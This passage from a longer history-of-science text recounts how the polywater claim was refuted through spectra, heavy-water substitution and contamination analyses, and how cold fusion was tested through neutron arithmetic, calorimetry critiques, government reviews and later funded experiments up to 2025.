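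Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland was an expert in this method, and according to Slate (2013) his laboratory had one of the world's two microscope spectrometers. In June 1969 he, Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards and two colleagues published the spectrum of polywater in *Science*. Its main bands were at 1,595, 1,410 and 1,360 cm⁻¹, and it matched none of the roughly 100,000 spectra on file. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reports that the group tested for impurities by several methods and found no significant silicon, only traces of sodium, and no sign of silica gel, oil or grease.

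This convinced many chemists who had doubted Derjaguin. Until then the evidence had been mostly measurements of physical properties, which an impurity could easily change. Now a respected specialist had a spectrum unlike any on record and had apparently ruled out the obvious contaminants.

But the search could have missed a mixture of common salts, because a mixture's spectrum need not match that of any single substance, however many are on file. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing later argued in *The spectra of polywater* (1971) that polywater resembled a mixture of carbonates and short-chain carboxylates, which are salts of acids such as acetic acid. Handling the capillaries could have left these salts on them.

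Two groups that were trying to make polywater told Physics Today that nobody had used a capillary for more than one sample, which suggested that something from the glass was getting into the water. Lippincott replied that using new tubes had been convenient and that he saw no reason why they could not be reused. Reusing a tube would have been an easy way to test whether the glass was involved.

### Structures for a substance nobody had analysed

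Lippincott's group also proposed that each hydrogen atom in polywater sat exactly halfway between two oxygen atoms, instead of much closer to one as in ordinary water, and that the oxygen atoms formed sheets of hexagons. They estimated the strength of this symmetrical bond at 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 for an ordinary hydrogen bond.

Leland Allen and Peter Kollman tested a structure of this kind in *Science* in 1970. They assumed that the substance was pure water whose molecules formed flat rings joined by symmetrical hydrogen bonds. They estimated its energy with CNDO/2, a method that simplifies the behaviour of electrons enough for a computer of the time to handle. In their calculation, the structure was stable and seemed to fit the reported properties. Manning and colleagues objected that Allen and Kollman had given the bonds at the edges of the rings a different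 length. This made the model more stable, but the added stability would almost disappear in a large sheet, which has few edge bonds for its size.

The Canadians ran the same method on Lippincott's hexagon, and the result depended on what they compared it with. The ring was 157 kilocalories per mole more stable than six separate water molecules whose bonds had been stretched to 1.15 ångströms to match it. The method predicted a length of 1.02 for ordinary water. Stretching the bonds took about 30 kilocalories per molecule, or 180 for six, which was more than the ring's 157-kilocalorie advantage. Compared with a ring of six ordinary molecules, as in one form of ice, the polywater ring was 70 kilocalories less stable. They did not treat this as a refutation either, since the method was tuned to the shape of ordinary water. Such calculations, they wrote, would remain "inconclusive and misleading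 until the existence of polywater is proven".

Other theorists proposed chains, stars and four-sided clusters. *Structure of "polywater"* (1969) recommended clusters shaped like rhombic dodecahedra, because their features were "less unattractive" than those of several earlier models. These models were not evidence that polywater existed, but a chemist who saw so many of them in good journals could easily assume that somebody had already checked the composition. Allen and Kollman withdrew their model in 1971, partly because better calculations gave the symmetrical bond a much higher energy than the normal one.

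### The thermodynamic objection

Anyone could have raised a more basic problem without having a sample. Derjaguin believed that polywater was the most stable form of water. Its low vapour pressure seemed to support this, because in a closed vessel ordinary water would evaporate and condense into the polywater. But if polywater was more stable, and a few days in contact with quartz was enough to make it, it should already have been everywhere. In 1970 the chemist Joel Hildebrand pointed out that water and silica, the material of quartz and sand, had been in contact for millions of years, and asked why there was any ordinary water left. The year before, the physicist Frank Donahoe had warned in *Nature* that polywater might turn the world's water into polywater, and had called it "the most dangerous material on earth".

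A less stable form can survive if changing it takes enough energy, which is why diamond does not turn into graphite at room temperature. Manning and colleagues considered the possibility that a high energy barrier might have protected ordinary water in the same way, and that it could be overcome only at a silica surface. But silica surfaces are found all over the Earth, so proponents would have had to explain why fresh quartz converted water in the laboratory but quartz sand on beaches did not.

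An explanation based on impurities did not face this difficulty, because dissolved salts lower water's freezing point and vapour pressure and raise its boiling point. The objection therefore made polywater very unlikely, but it left open what was in the tubes and what produced the spectrum.

### Dirty samples

The first serious analysis used Derjaguin's own material. He gave 25 samples to V. L. Talrose, a Soviet specialist in mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by breaking them up and weighing the fragments. Talrose found lipids and phospholipids, fatty substances common in living things, in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. Derjaguin replied that only those 25 samples were contaminated. According to Rousseau, the results appeared in an obscure journal, so most Western chemists probably never saw them.

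Denis Rousseau began working on polywater with Sergio Porto at the University of Southern California. At first they wondered whether it might extend human life. They planned to study its vibrations by shining a laser on it and measuring the scattered light, but the laser turned the sample into a black char, which water cannot form because it contains no carbon.

Rousseau moved to Bell Laboratories in the summer of 1969. Managers there worried that polywater had seeped into the transatlantic telephone cables, and they gave his samples the highest priority. The company's analytical chemists found up to 60 per cent sodium, 15 per cent chlorine and 15 per cent sulphate in them. Rousseau, Robert Davis of Purdue University and a colleague later used electron spectroscopy, a new technique that identifies elements in very small samples by the energies of the electrons that X-rays knock out of them.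 They found many impurities and little water.

Supporters accepted that Rousseau's samples were dirty but said that theirs were not. At a 1970 meeting at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, someone asked Derjaguin about the impurities other laboratories had found. "I can't be responsible for the results that are bad and not by us," he replied. By then Lippincott was admitting that he had problems with impurities and had struggled to repeat his earlier findings. Stromberg was also saying that new evidence cast serious doubt on the polymer.

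Derjaguin's reply was not unreasonable in itself. A contaminated sample in New Jersey did not prove that one in Moscow was contaminated, and even a dirty sample might contain some polywater. He also reported that polywater kept its properties after distillation, which should have left any dissolved quartz behind. Manning and colleagues answered that some compounds of silicon and boron can distil too. To settle the matter by analysis, chemists would have had to examine every believer's samples, and Derjaguin had already rejected the result when Talrose examined his.

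### Heavy water

Rousseau's next experiment avoided the question of whose samples were clean. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium replaces hydrogen. Deuterium has twice the mass of hydrogen but nearly the same chemistry, so the bond stays about as stiff while μ nearly doubles. Any vibration that mainly moves hydrogen should therefore fall to about 0.72 of its original frequency. If the band at 1,595 cm⁻¹ came from hydrogen vibrating between two oxygen atoms, as supporters claimed, it should have moved to about 1,150 cm⁻¹.

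The spectrum of polywater made from heavy water was identical to that of polywater made from ordinary water, so the bands did not come from the hydrogen in the water.

This experiment was decisive because the spectrum was both the supporters' best evidence and their way of recognising polywater. They could not easily say that Rousseau had made the wrong substance, since it had the right spectrum. Cleaner samples would not have helped them either, because clean polywater with the same bands would have failed the same test. The method, which chemists call isotope substitution, works as a control because it changes one property of the supposed cause that must affect the signal, whereas Wood's test in Nancy removed the supposed cause altogether.

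A believer in polywater could still have argued that hydrogen from damp air or the glass had replaced the deuterium. Manning and colleagues did find ordinary water mixed into their own heavy-water product, and thought it had come from the glass. But the replacement would have had to be almost complete to leave no trace of deuterium in the spectrum. A second group, at Tyco Laboratories in Massachusetts, also reported that deuterium did not change the spectrum. Lippincott's laboratory could have run the same test in 1969.

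### Sweat and other contaminants

The heavy-water result did not show where the bands came from. *Time* reported that Rousseau got his next idea from an article about the analysis of Derjaguin's 25 samples, which contained fatty substances also found in sweat. In June 1970 he played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt, dried the sweat to a gummy residue and recorded its spectrum. It looked strikingly similar to polywater's spectrum, and *Science* published the comparison in January 1971. Davis explained that everyone gives off an invisible cloud of salts from the skin and lungs, and that glass can pick up these salts even when handled carefully.

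Sweat was probably not the only source. Manning and colleagues made larger amounts of polywater by passing water vapour through porous glass and concluded that it was mainly dissolved silica. Other groups blamed silicone grease or bicarbonate. Gardiner and colleagues got no condensates containing polywater when they steamed the apparatus thoroughly. Davis noted that plastic tubes never produced polywater, but this was weaker evidence, because supporters already thought that a quartz surface was necessary.

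Lippincott found contamination in his own laboratory. In February 1971 he began a study for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, under a contract worth $103,340. His progress report that August, *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (Lippincott, 1971), traced a spectrum that had puzzled his group for some time to sodium trifluoroacetate. The group had used the related acid in other work two years earlier, and enough remained around the laboratory to contaminate samples left in the open. Lippincott listed six problems with his original interpretation, including the deuterium result, and now thought a polymeric form of water "extremely unlikely". He also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly identified the compounds behind the 1969 spectrum.

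In August 1973 Derjaguin and his colleague N. V. Churaev wrote in *Nature* that impurities, not polymerised water, explained polywater's properties. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that Derjaguin made the same concession in a book that year. Unlike Blondlot, he changed his mind in print, though at least three years after he learned of Talrose's results.

Correcting the error depended on sensitive equipment and on people who knew how to analyse tiny samples. Manning and colleagues blamed the length of the affair largely on the lack of methods for analysing samples of a few micrograms. Most of the evidence against polywater came from chemists who made their own polywater, so they did not need Derjaguin's permission, whereas Wood had needed Blondlot's.

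### Did one paper stop the research?

Rousseau writes that after he published the sweat comparison, "nearly all research on polywater stopped". In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (2006), Eric Ackermann, a librarian at Radford University, counted the publications on polywater year by year. The middle column below covers journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, and the right-hand column adds other journals, reports and conference papers.

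| Year | Indexed papers | All publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1967 | 18 | 35 |
| 1968 | 14 | 20 |
| 1969 | 40 | 55 |
| 1970 | 89 | 132 |
| 1971 | 94 | 129 |
| 1972 | 27 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 | 13 |
| 1974 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 299 | 445 |

Counts differ with the bibliography. Elton and Spencer cite more than 160 papers for 1970 alone and more than 500 in all.

The sweat paper appeared at the start of 1971, but the number of indexed papers peaked that year and fell sharply only in 1972, by 71 per cent. Publication delays explain part of the lag, because many papers that came out in 1971 described work from 1970, including talks from the Lehigh meeting. Manning and colleagues found that by the later months of 1971 most papers were critical. Rousseau may therefore be right that few people started new work on polywater after January 1971. The paper counts cannot confirm this, however, and Lippincott's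 contract started about two weeks after the sweat paper appeared.

They also cannot show which result caused the fall, because the sodium analyses, the Lehigh meeting, the heavy-water experiment and several papers on silica and other contaminants all appeared within about eighteen months. The sweat paper was the most memorable of these, but it probably did less than the heavy-water result to refute the polymer hypothesis.

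### Papers as an epidemic

Ackermann called polywater a failed information epidemic, meaning that an exciting claim drew in many researchers, who published intensively and then left. When the work continues and becomes a lasting field, he calls it a knowledge epidemic. The comparison comes from models of disease. The simplest of these divides a population of N people into S who could catch the disease, I who have it and R who have recovered:

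dS/dt = −βSI/N
dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which people pass the disease on, and γ is the rate at which they recover. The number infected grows while βS/N exceeds γ, and falls once too few susceptible people are left. For a research topic, the infected are the people publishing on it. The model produces a steep rise and then a fall, much like the polywater counts.

But Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues note in *The power of a good idea* that no immune system clears an idea from someone's head, and that it is hard to say who was susceptible to it. They fitted several epidemic models to the early spread of Feynman diagrams, a way of organising calculations in particle physics. Their best-fitting model included sceptics, who compete with adopters for new recruits. It fitted the first six years of data about equally well whether the adopters or the sceptics were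 going to win. Feynman diagrams became a standard tool of physics, so the fate of even a successful idea could look undecided at that stage.

The simple models also treat everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (Kiss, Broom and colleagues, 2009) used citations between fields to follow research on kinesin, a protein that moves materials around inside cells. The model fitted better when it used the real pattern of citations than when it linked all fields equally. But the estimated delay before a field took up the topic was 4 years by one measure of fit and 15.5 years by another.

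Ackermann's polywater counts combine supporters and critics, so a chemist who published a refutation counts as infected. The counts therefore measure attention to polywater rather than belief in it. Stradling's tally of N-ray papers separated the two groups.

Ackermann tested six possible signs of a failed epidemic on polywater and cold fusion. The number of authors per paper did not generally increase, and quick-publication journals dominated only in some of the polywater years. He did find the other four signs: founding papers, a rapid rise and fall in authors, a similar rise and fall in papers, and work spread across several disciplines. He concedes that the presence of founding papers is almost true by definition, that authors and papers rise and fall together, and that he did not have a normal literature for comparing the spread across disciplines. That leaves mainly the rise and fall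 in papers, which nobody could have recognized in 1970, when the count had more than doubled in a year and had not yet fallen.

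## Cold fusion, 1989 to the present

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small glass cell at room temperature. Physicists had a strong argument against the claim almost at once, because Pons and Fleischmann's own figures for heat and neutrons were inconsistent by a factor of about a billion, whereas chemists had needed years to analyse polywater properly because they had so little of it. Most scientists dropped cold fusion within two or three years. Perhaps a few hundred carried on, and since 2015 Google and the US government have paid for new experiments.

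### A palladium rod in heavy water

Fusion joins two light nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so forcing them together normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann hoped palladium could bring them together without such heat, because the metal can absorb almost one hydrogen atom for each of its own atoms.

In Fleischmann and Pons's cell, a platinum wire surrounded a palladium rod 10 centimetres long and 1 to 4 millimetres thick, in heavy water containing a lithium salt. An electric current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, some of which entered the palladium. According to *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (Physics Today, June 1989), they reported more than 10 watts of unexplained heat per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours.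 One morning they had found that a rod had melted and part of the apparatus was destroyed. Cheves Walling, a colleague at Utah, said that burning all the hydrogen a rod could hold would release less heat than they reported.

The idea was less absurd than it sounds. Fusion does happen near room temperature when a muon, a particle like an electron but 207 times heavier, holds two deuterium nuclei close together, although making the muons takes more energy than the fusion gives back. The voltage on the palladium also seemed to supply an enormous squeeze. For a voltage E, the equivalent pressure of deuterium gas in atmospheres is

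P = exp(2FE/RT),

where F is the Faraday constant, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, 0.8 volts gives about 10²⁷ atmospheres.

This is only the pressure at which an ideal gas would enter the metal as readily. In the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), an expert panel for the US Energy Department explained that real deuterium is not an ideal gas and much of it bubbles away, so the amount in the palladium corresponded to only about 15,000 atmospheres. Deuterium atoms in palladium stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in a deuterium molecule. Even at the molecule's closer spacing, fusion is so rare that a mass of deuterium equal to the sun's would produce about one reaction a year.

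Chemists had already drawn a wrong conclusion from palladium experiments in 1926, when Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters reported in Berlin that the metal had turned hydrogen into helium. The helium had come from the air, and they retracted the claim.

### The race with Jones

Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, was running similar cells but looking for neutrons instead of heat. He suspected that fusion inside the Earth helped keep it hot. In September 1988 the Energy Department asked him to review a research proposal from Pons and Fleischmann.

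In Rousseau's account, the two groups met early in 1989 and agreed on 6 March to meet at the Federal Express office on the 24th and send their papers to *Nature* together. Pons and Fleischmann sent a paper to a different journal on 11 March and held their press conference on the 23rd. Jones heard about it and faxed his own paper to *Nature* a day early. The other journal later printed two pages of corrections to Pons and Fleischmann's paper, including the addition of a missing co-author, the graduate student Marvin Hawkins. Labinger and Weininger attribute the haste to worries about priority, particularly patent rights.

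Within hours, laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment. About 7,000 chemists attended a session on it in April. Two groups at Texas A&M University and one at Stanford reported excess heat. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons but withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. The president of the University of Utah suggested to Congress that it contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute, according to a later account in Physics Today.

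### What one watt of fusion gives off

Two deuterium nuclei usually fuse in one of two ways, which experiments with particle beams show to be about equally likely:

D + D → helium-3 + neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV
D + D → tritium + proton, releasing 4.03 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The average reaction therefore releases 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and one watt of heat requires

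1 / (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second.

Half of deuterium fusion reactions produce a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat should come with about 850 billion neutrons a second. At 10 watts per cubic centimetre, each cubic centimetre of palladium should have given off nearly 10¹³ neutrons a second, but Pons and Fleischmann's measurement implied about 10⁴. Rousseau remarks that the neutrons needed to explain their heat would have killed everyone in the room.

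Anyone who knew some nuclear physics could do this calculation from the published numbers, without palladium or access to the Utah laboratory. The same calculation applied to every later report of a watt of heat without a matching number of neutrons. Pons and Fleischmann had noticed the discrepancy themselves and proposed that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process.

The Energy Department's panel considered one such process, in which nearly all the reactions somehow made tritium. Those reactions would release no neutrons themselves, but each tritium nucleus would fly off with about 1 MeV of energy and hit the deuterium around it, and some of these collisions would produce neutrons. The panel calculated that one watt of fusion power would still yield about 100 million neutrons a second.

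Supporters more often suggested that the deuterium fused to form helium-4. Deuterium fusion normally produces helium-4 only about once in ten million reactions, and releases a 23.85 MeV gamma ray when it does. Supporters thought the palladium might absorb this energy as heat. The panel objected that the reaction's outcome depends on events at a scale some ten thousand times smaller than an atom, so the surrounding metal should hardly affect it. Any process that passed the energy to the metal would also produce detectable radiation. Engineers had studied similar gamma rays in fission reactors for four decades, and would almost certainly have noticed if some of them had turned directly into heat.

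Jones's claim did not have this problem, because he reported no heat and an average of only 0.06 neutrons a second. He had repeated the experiment with ordinary water and seen no neutrons. But his signal was close to the background, some of which came from cosmic rays. In *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989), a group led by Moshe Gai of Yale used a more sensitive detector and found that any neutron emission was at least 50 times weaker than Jones had reported. Jones and his colleagues later looked for radiation from palladium cells like those of Pons and Fleischmann, and reported a null result in *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-Ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells*.

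### How a cell can seem to produce heat

The neutron argument showed that ordinary fusion was not heating the cells, but it did not explain the heat. To find excess heat, an experimenter subtracts the expected heat from the measured heat. At a voltage V and a current I, the electrical power going in is VI. Splitting heavy water uses 1.53 watts for each ampere, and in an open cell the escaping deuterium and oxygen should carry that energy away. So

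excess heat = measured heat − (V − 1.53)I.

A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere should give off 3.47 watts of heat if none of the gas it produces recombines. If a fifth of the gas recombines into heavy water inside the cell, the heat rises by 0.31 watts, and an experimenter who assumes no recombination reports an excess of 6 per cent of the input power. The panel noted that the excess in most of the early reports was well below 1.53 watts per ampere, the heat that full recombination would release, so the result depended heavily on the assumption that no gas recombined. Most groups that deliberately recombined all the gas in a closed cell saw no excess.

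Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, found other sources of error. If nobody stirred the liquid, the temperature reading depended on where the thermometer was. He also examined Pons and Fleischmann's largest figures, in which a cell gave out more power than it took in. Only one of their three methods of calculation gave results well above 100 per cent. It assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which Lewis thought was about six times too low.

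Lewis's group ran five cells with several kinds of palladium rod, compared them with ordinary-water cells, and found no excess heat, neutrons or tritium. The group then melted the used palladium to release any trapped helium. It found none, though its method could detect several thousand times less helium than one watt of fusion would produce in an hour. At Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, David Williams and colleagues tested palladium rods, castings, beads and ribbons in eleven cells for up to 33 days. They also ran fourteen control cells with ordinary water or with platinum instead of palladium. They found no excess heat or radiation either.

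The panel's table of heat experiments lists Utah's controls as "none". Rousseau thought the obvious control was a cell with ordinary water, which contains hardly any deuterium. If that cell had produced the same heat, deuterium fusion could not have been the cause. He had used the reverse of this test against polywater.

A control with ordinary water would have been less decisive for cold fusion, however. The early groups at Texas A&M and Stanford tried ordinary water and reported excess heat only with heavy water. But heavy water conducts electricity less well, so a cell containing it runs hotter at the same current, and a calibration error may affect the two cells differently.

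### The gamma-ray line and the tritium

Pons and Fleischmann inferred most of their neutrons from gamma rays. When hydrogen in the surrounding water bath captures a neutron, it gives off a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV, and they published a spectrum with a peak near that energy. To check what such a peak should look like, Richard Petrasso, Ronald Parker and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put californium, which emits neutrons, in water and recorded the gamma rays with a similar detector. The peak they recorded was broad, and their spectrum also contained peaks from natural radioactivity, which fixed the energy scale. Pons and Fleischmann's peak was about half the minimum width their detector could have produced, and its energy was wrong. At a meeting in Los Angeles that May, Pons admitted errors in the neutron measurements but stood by the heat measurements.

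Tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, took longer to explain. Commercial heavy water already contains some, and electrolysis concentrates it because the lighter deuterium escapes more readily as gas. The panel thought this explained most of the early reports, including the one from Utah. But it could not explain the tritium in John Bockris's cells at Texas A&M, which reached as much as 10¹⁴ atoms per millilitre within hours. Wolf (1990), also from Texas A&M, reported up to 10¹⁶ atoms of tritium in nine cells, and neutrons in three of about 200 experiments, all three with the same piece of palladium.

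But fusion could not have made that much tritium without also making neutrons. Wolf had looked for them in cells like Bockris's and found at most one a second. Even if fusion had produced only tritium, the collisions that followed should have produced at least ten thousand times that many neutrons. Rousseau, who considered tritium the strongest evidence for cold fusion, writes that by June 1990 investigators had shown it was a contaminant in the palladium. This does not prove that every laboratory reporting tritium had contaminated palladium. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in India also reported large amounts of tritium, but it too found too few neutrons, by a factor of about a thousand.

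### Five weeks in Pons's laboratory

Pons let physicists from his own university, led by Michael Salamon, set up detectors beside his cells. Neutrons from deuterium fusion start with 2.45 MeV of energy and travel about 5 centimetres through water between collisions, and less as they slow down. Each cell sat in several inches of water, so the bath would have captured most of the neutrons and given off the 2.22 MeV gamma rays that Pons and Fleischmann had claimed to see.

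The detectors ran almost continuously for five weeks. In *Limits on the Emission of Neutrons, (Gamma)-Rays, Electrons and Protons*, Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990) reported no sign of fusion above limits between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ watts, depending on the reaction. According to Rousseau, they found no fusion products whether or not the cells were producing heat. When Salamon said that they had not seen a "peep" or an "iota", Pons replied that they should perhaps have been "searching harder for nuclear particles instead of peeps and iotas".

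This visit had the same advantage as Wood's to Nancy and Langmuir's to New York. The cells were Pons's own, so he could not say that Salamon had bought the wrong palladium or stopped too soon. Wood had needed to act in secret, but Salamon's group did not, because a gamma-ray detector's counts do not depend on what the people in the room expect.

### The experimenter's regress

Supporters offered many explanations for the failures in other laboratories. The palladium might be the wrong kind or size, the current too low, the run too short, or some unknown impurity missing. This is another case of the experimenter's regress, which Harry Collins first described in a study of the search for gravitational waves. If a cell counts as good only when it produces heat, no number of failed replications can count against the claim.

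The panel saw the same difficulty, writing that any good experiment with a negative result could be "discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons". It therefore compared the supporters' explanations for failed experiments with their own reported successes. Groups had reported excess heat with many kinds of palladium and at currents as low as 8 milliamperes per square centimetre, while others had seen nothing at much higher currents. Some cells had supposedly started producing heat within hours. The panel found no condition that separated the successes from the failures. In most cases, when a group that reported heat gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, that laboratory could not confirm the result.

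Calibration avoids part of the regress. Petrasso's group could use californium, a neutron source, to show that it knew how to identify the signal from neutrons in water, whether or not cold fusion was real. An experimenter can similarly test a calorimeter, which measures heat, with an electric heater of known power. The philosopher William McKinney argued that exposing the false gamma-ray peak was the decisive blow, and that such objective analysis lets scientists escape Collins's regress. But cold fusion itself has no standard source, so nobody could calibrate a cell against one.

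Nuclear theory settled the remaining questions for most physicists. They did not need to know how to make a good cell, because they could check the ones whose owners said they worked. If fusion produced the heat, those cells had to give off particles in known amounts, and they did not. Supporters could still reply that the theory was wrong, as crystallographers had been wrong about quasicrystals, but Shechtman's diffraction spots were sharp and other laboratories could reproduce them. To accept cold fusion, physicists would have had to accept a fusion rate 40 to 50 orders of magnitude higher than they calculated, and different fusion products, on the evidence of heat that most laboratories could not find.

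Supporters and critics of cold fusion disagree less than it seems. Peter Hagelstein of MIT, one of the best-known theorists among the supporters, accepts that known nuclear reactions would have produced energetic particles. Hagelstein (2009) concluded that either the heat was an experimental error or some new physical process was responsible. Most physicists agree that these are the options, but they think error is far more likely, because calorimetry often goes wrong and nobody has found a nuclear reaction that behaves like this.

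### Two reviews

The Energy Department's panel had more than twenty members, most of them physicists and chemists, and worked for about six months. Its members visited laboratories, held five public meetings and read unpublished results. The department's laboratories had been spending about $1 million a month on attempts to repeat the work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, and the panel put total US spending at several tens of millions of dollars. The panel listed eighteen heat experiments from papers and manuscripts, and researchers had found no excess heat in thirteen of them. None of the laboratories its members visited could show them a cell that was producing excess heat at the time.

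In November 1989 the panel advised against any special programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. It did not claim to have disproved every report. It could not explain a few sudden bursts of heat, which seemed too large to come from poor calibration alone. In one case, a group at Utah had reported 35 watts for 90 minutes. Nobody found extra tritium afterwards, so the panel ruled out deuterium fusion as the cause.

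Fifteen years later, some of the remaining researchers persuaded the Department of Energy to review the evidence again. The researchers chose the evidence, and eighteen reviewers assessed it, half by post and half at a one-day meeting. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records that the reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions, two-thirds did not find it conclusive, one was convinced, and the others were somewhat convinced. Most reviewers complained that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. No reviewer recommended a dedicated programme, though nearly all thought agencies should consider individual proposals.

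Both sides could quote the review in their favour. In a response to it, Beaudette (2005) emphasised that half the reviewers had found the evidence for excess heat compelling. That is a reasonable summary of one paragraph of the review, but some of the reviewers who accepted the heat did not accept that nuclear reactions caused it. Neither review included a new experiment, so the reviewers could judge the evidence and advise on funding but could not determine whether a particular calorimeter's readings had been correct.

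### Why the field shrank but did not end

Ackermann compared cold fusion with polywater, using a bibliography that lists 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989, 320 in 1990, 177 in 1991, 96 in 1992 and 20 in 2001. Papers were still appearing, and he stopped at 2001 only so that he would have thirteen years of data for each topic. The counts for both topics include papers by critics.

The readership changed too. Ackermann sorted the papers in indexed journals by the journal's subject. In 1989 about 16 per cent were in journals of nuclear science and technology, and many of the rest were in physics, chemistry or general journals such as *Nature*. In 2001, 13 of the 17 papers were in nuclear journals, and none were in physics or general journals.

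Polywater's supporters had defined it by its spectrum, which gave Rousseau something definite to refute, but cold fusion had no such definition. Labinger and Weininger point out that its researchers were not committed to any one theory, so they could still claim excess heat after the neutron evidence failed, and an error in one person's calorimeter did not discredit another's. For example, Walling at first reported helium-4 at Utah in about the right amount, but it had leaked in from the air. Melvin Miles, whose own early cells had shown no excess heat, later reported excess heat with helium-4 roughly in proportion, and neither with ordinary water. If that is right, it answers several of the original objections. The 2004 reviewers saw reports of helium in only five of sixteen heat-producing cells, mostly near the background level, and some of them again suspected air.

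By then hardly anyone outside the field was checking. Miles complained about this in a letter to a chemistry magazine in 2003, and nobody replied. The sociologist Bart Simon called the result "undead science" in his 2002 book of that name. In a passage quoted by Labinger and Weininger, he wrote that the researchers had few later criticisms to answer and that critics "always drag them back to debates from 1989". Most physicists were sensible to spend their time on other things, but this meant they ignored both better experiments and new mistakes.

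In a Savannah River National Laboratory report (SRNL 2012), a critic described reanalysing one researcher's heat data on the assumption that no nuclear reactions had occurred. Small changes in the calibration constants were enough to explain the excess heat. This doesn't show that the calibration had changed, or that the same explanation fits other experiments. But some of the 2004 reviewers had noted that the claimed excess was only a few per cent of the power supplied. If a cell takes in 10 watts, a 3 per cent error is enough to produce 0.3 watts of apparent excess heat.

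Small groups could also afford the equipment to keep going, and the possible reward was enormous. Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion* reported that about 150 people attended the field's tenth international conference in 2003, and that perhaps several hundred were working on the subject worldwide. Some of them preferred to call it low-energy nuclear reactions. The US Defense Intelligence Agency described the research as "increasing and gaining acceptance" in the full title of its *Technology Forecast* (2009), although Ackermann's counts had been falling for most of the period he covered.

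### New money for an old claim

In 2015 Google began funding a group of mainstream scientists, from institutions including MIT, the University of British Columbia and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, to test cold fusion again. *Google funds cold fusion research* puts the cost at about $10 million. The group worked without publicity until it published its results in *Nature*. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) wrote that the scientific community might have dismissed the subject too early, but that they had found no evidence of the effect.

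The programme had three main parts. The researchers heated metal powders in hydrogen, which some supporters say produces excess heat, and found none in 420 tests. They fired pulses of hot deuterium ions at palladium to test a 1990s claim that this produces tritium, and detected none. They also tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium as supporters think the effect requires, but could not make stable samples at those concentrations. The first two results count against the claims they tested. Supporters can still say that the third part never reached the necessary conditions. This objection is more specific than those of 1989, because researchers can measure how much deuterium the metal contains.

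ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, held a workshop on the subject in 2021. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, advised researchers there to use closed cells, keep their materials consistent, and look for nuclear products as well as heat. In 2023 the agency announced $10 million for eight projects meant to settle whether low-energy nuclear reactions are real. The grants show that the agency thought the question worth a modest sum, close to what both Energy Department reviews had recommended, but they are not evidence that the 1989 cells worked.

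In August 2025, the group of Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the *Nature* paper on Google's programme, reported an experiment in which fusion did occur. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top machine that combines a particle accelerator with an electrochemical cell. The accelerator drives deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. On the other side, the cell loads more deuterium into the palladium by electrolysis, much as Pons and Fleischmann did. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette reports that switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent.

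The researchers identified the fusion by its neutrons rather than its heat. The reactions released only about a billionth of a watt, which corresponds to roughly 850 neutrons a second by the earlier arithmetic. The machine uses far more energy than it produces, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025).

The result supports one part of the 1989 idea, that electrolysis can put enough deuterium into palladium to affect a fusion experiment. Critics had always accepted that palladium absorbs deuterium, but disputed that the deuterium would then fuse by itself. In the new machine, the accelerator supplies the energy that brings the nuclei together, and more deuterium in the target gives the incoming ions more nuclei to hit. Pons and Fleischmann claimed billions of times as much power without an accelerator.

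## Water memory, arsenic life, fast neutrinos and LK-99, 1988 to 2025

Chemists took about ten years to agree on polywater, and most physicists dropped cold fusion within two or three. Four other claims since 1988 faced a decisive test sooner, two of them within about a month. In 1988 a French immunologist reported that water keeps the effect of a substance after the last molecule has gone. The later claims concerned a bacterium that seemed to build its DNA with arsenic, neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and LK-99, a grey material whose discoverers thought it conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. How long each error lasted depended mainly on who could examine the faulty part and how many people were trying to.

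### An antibody diluted to nothing

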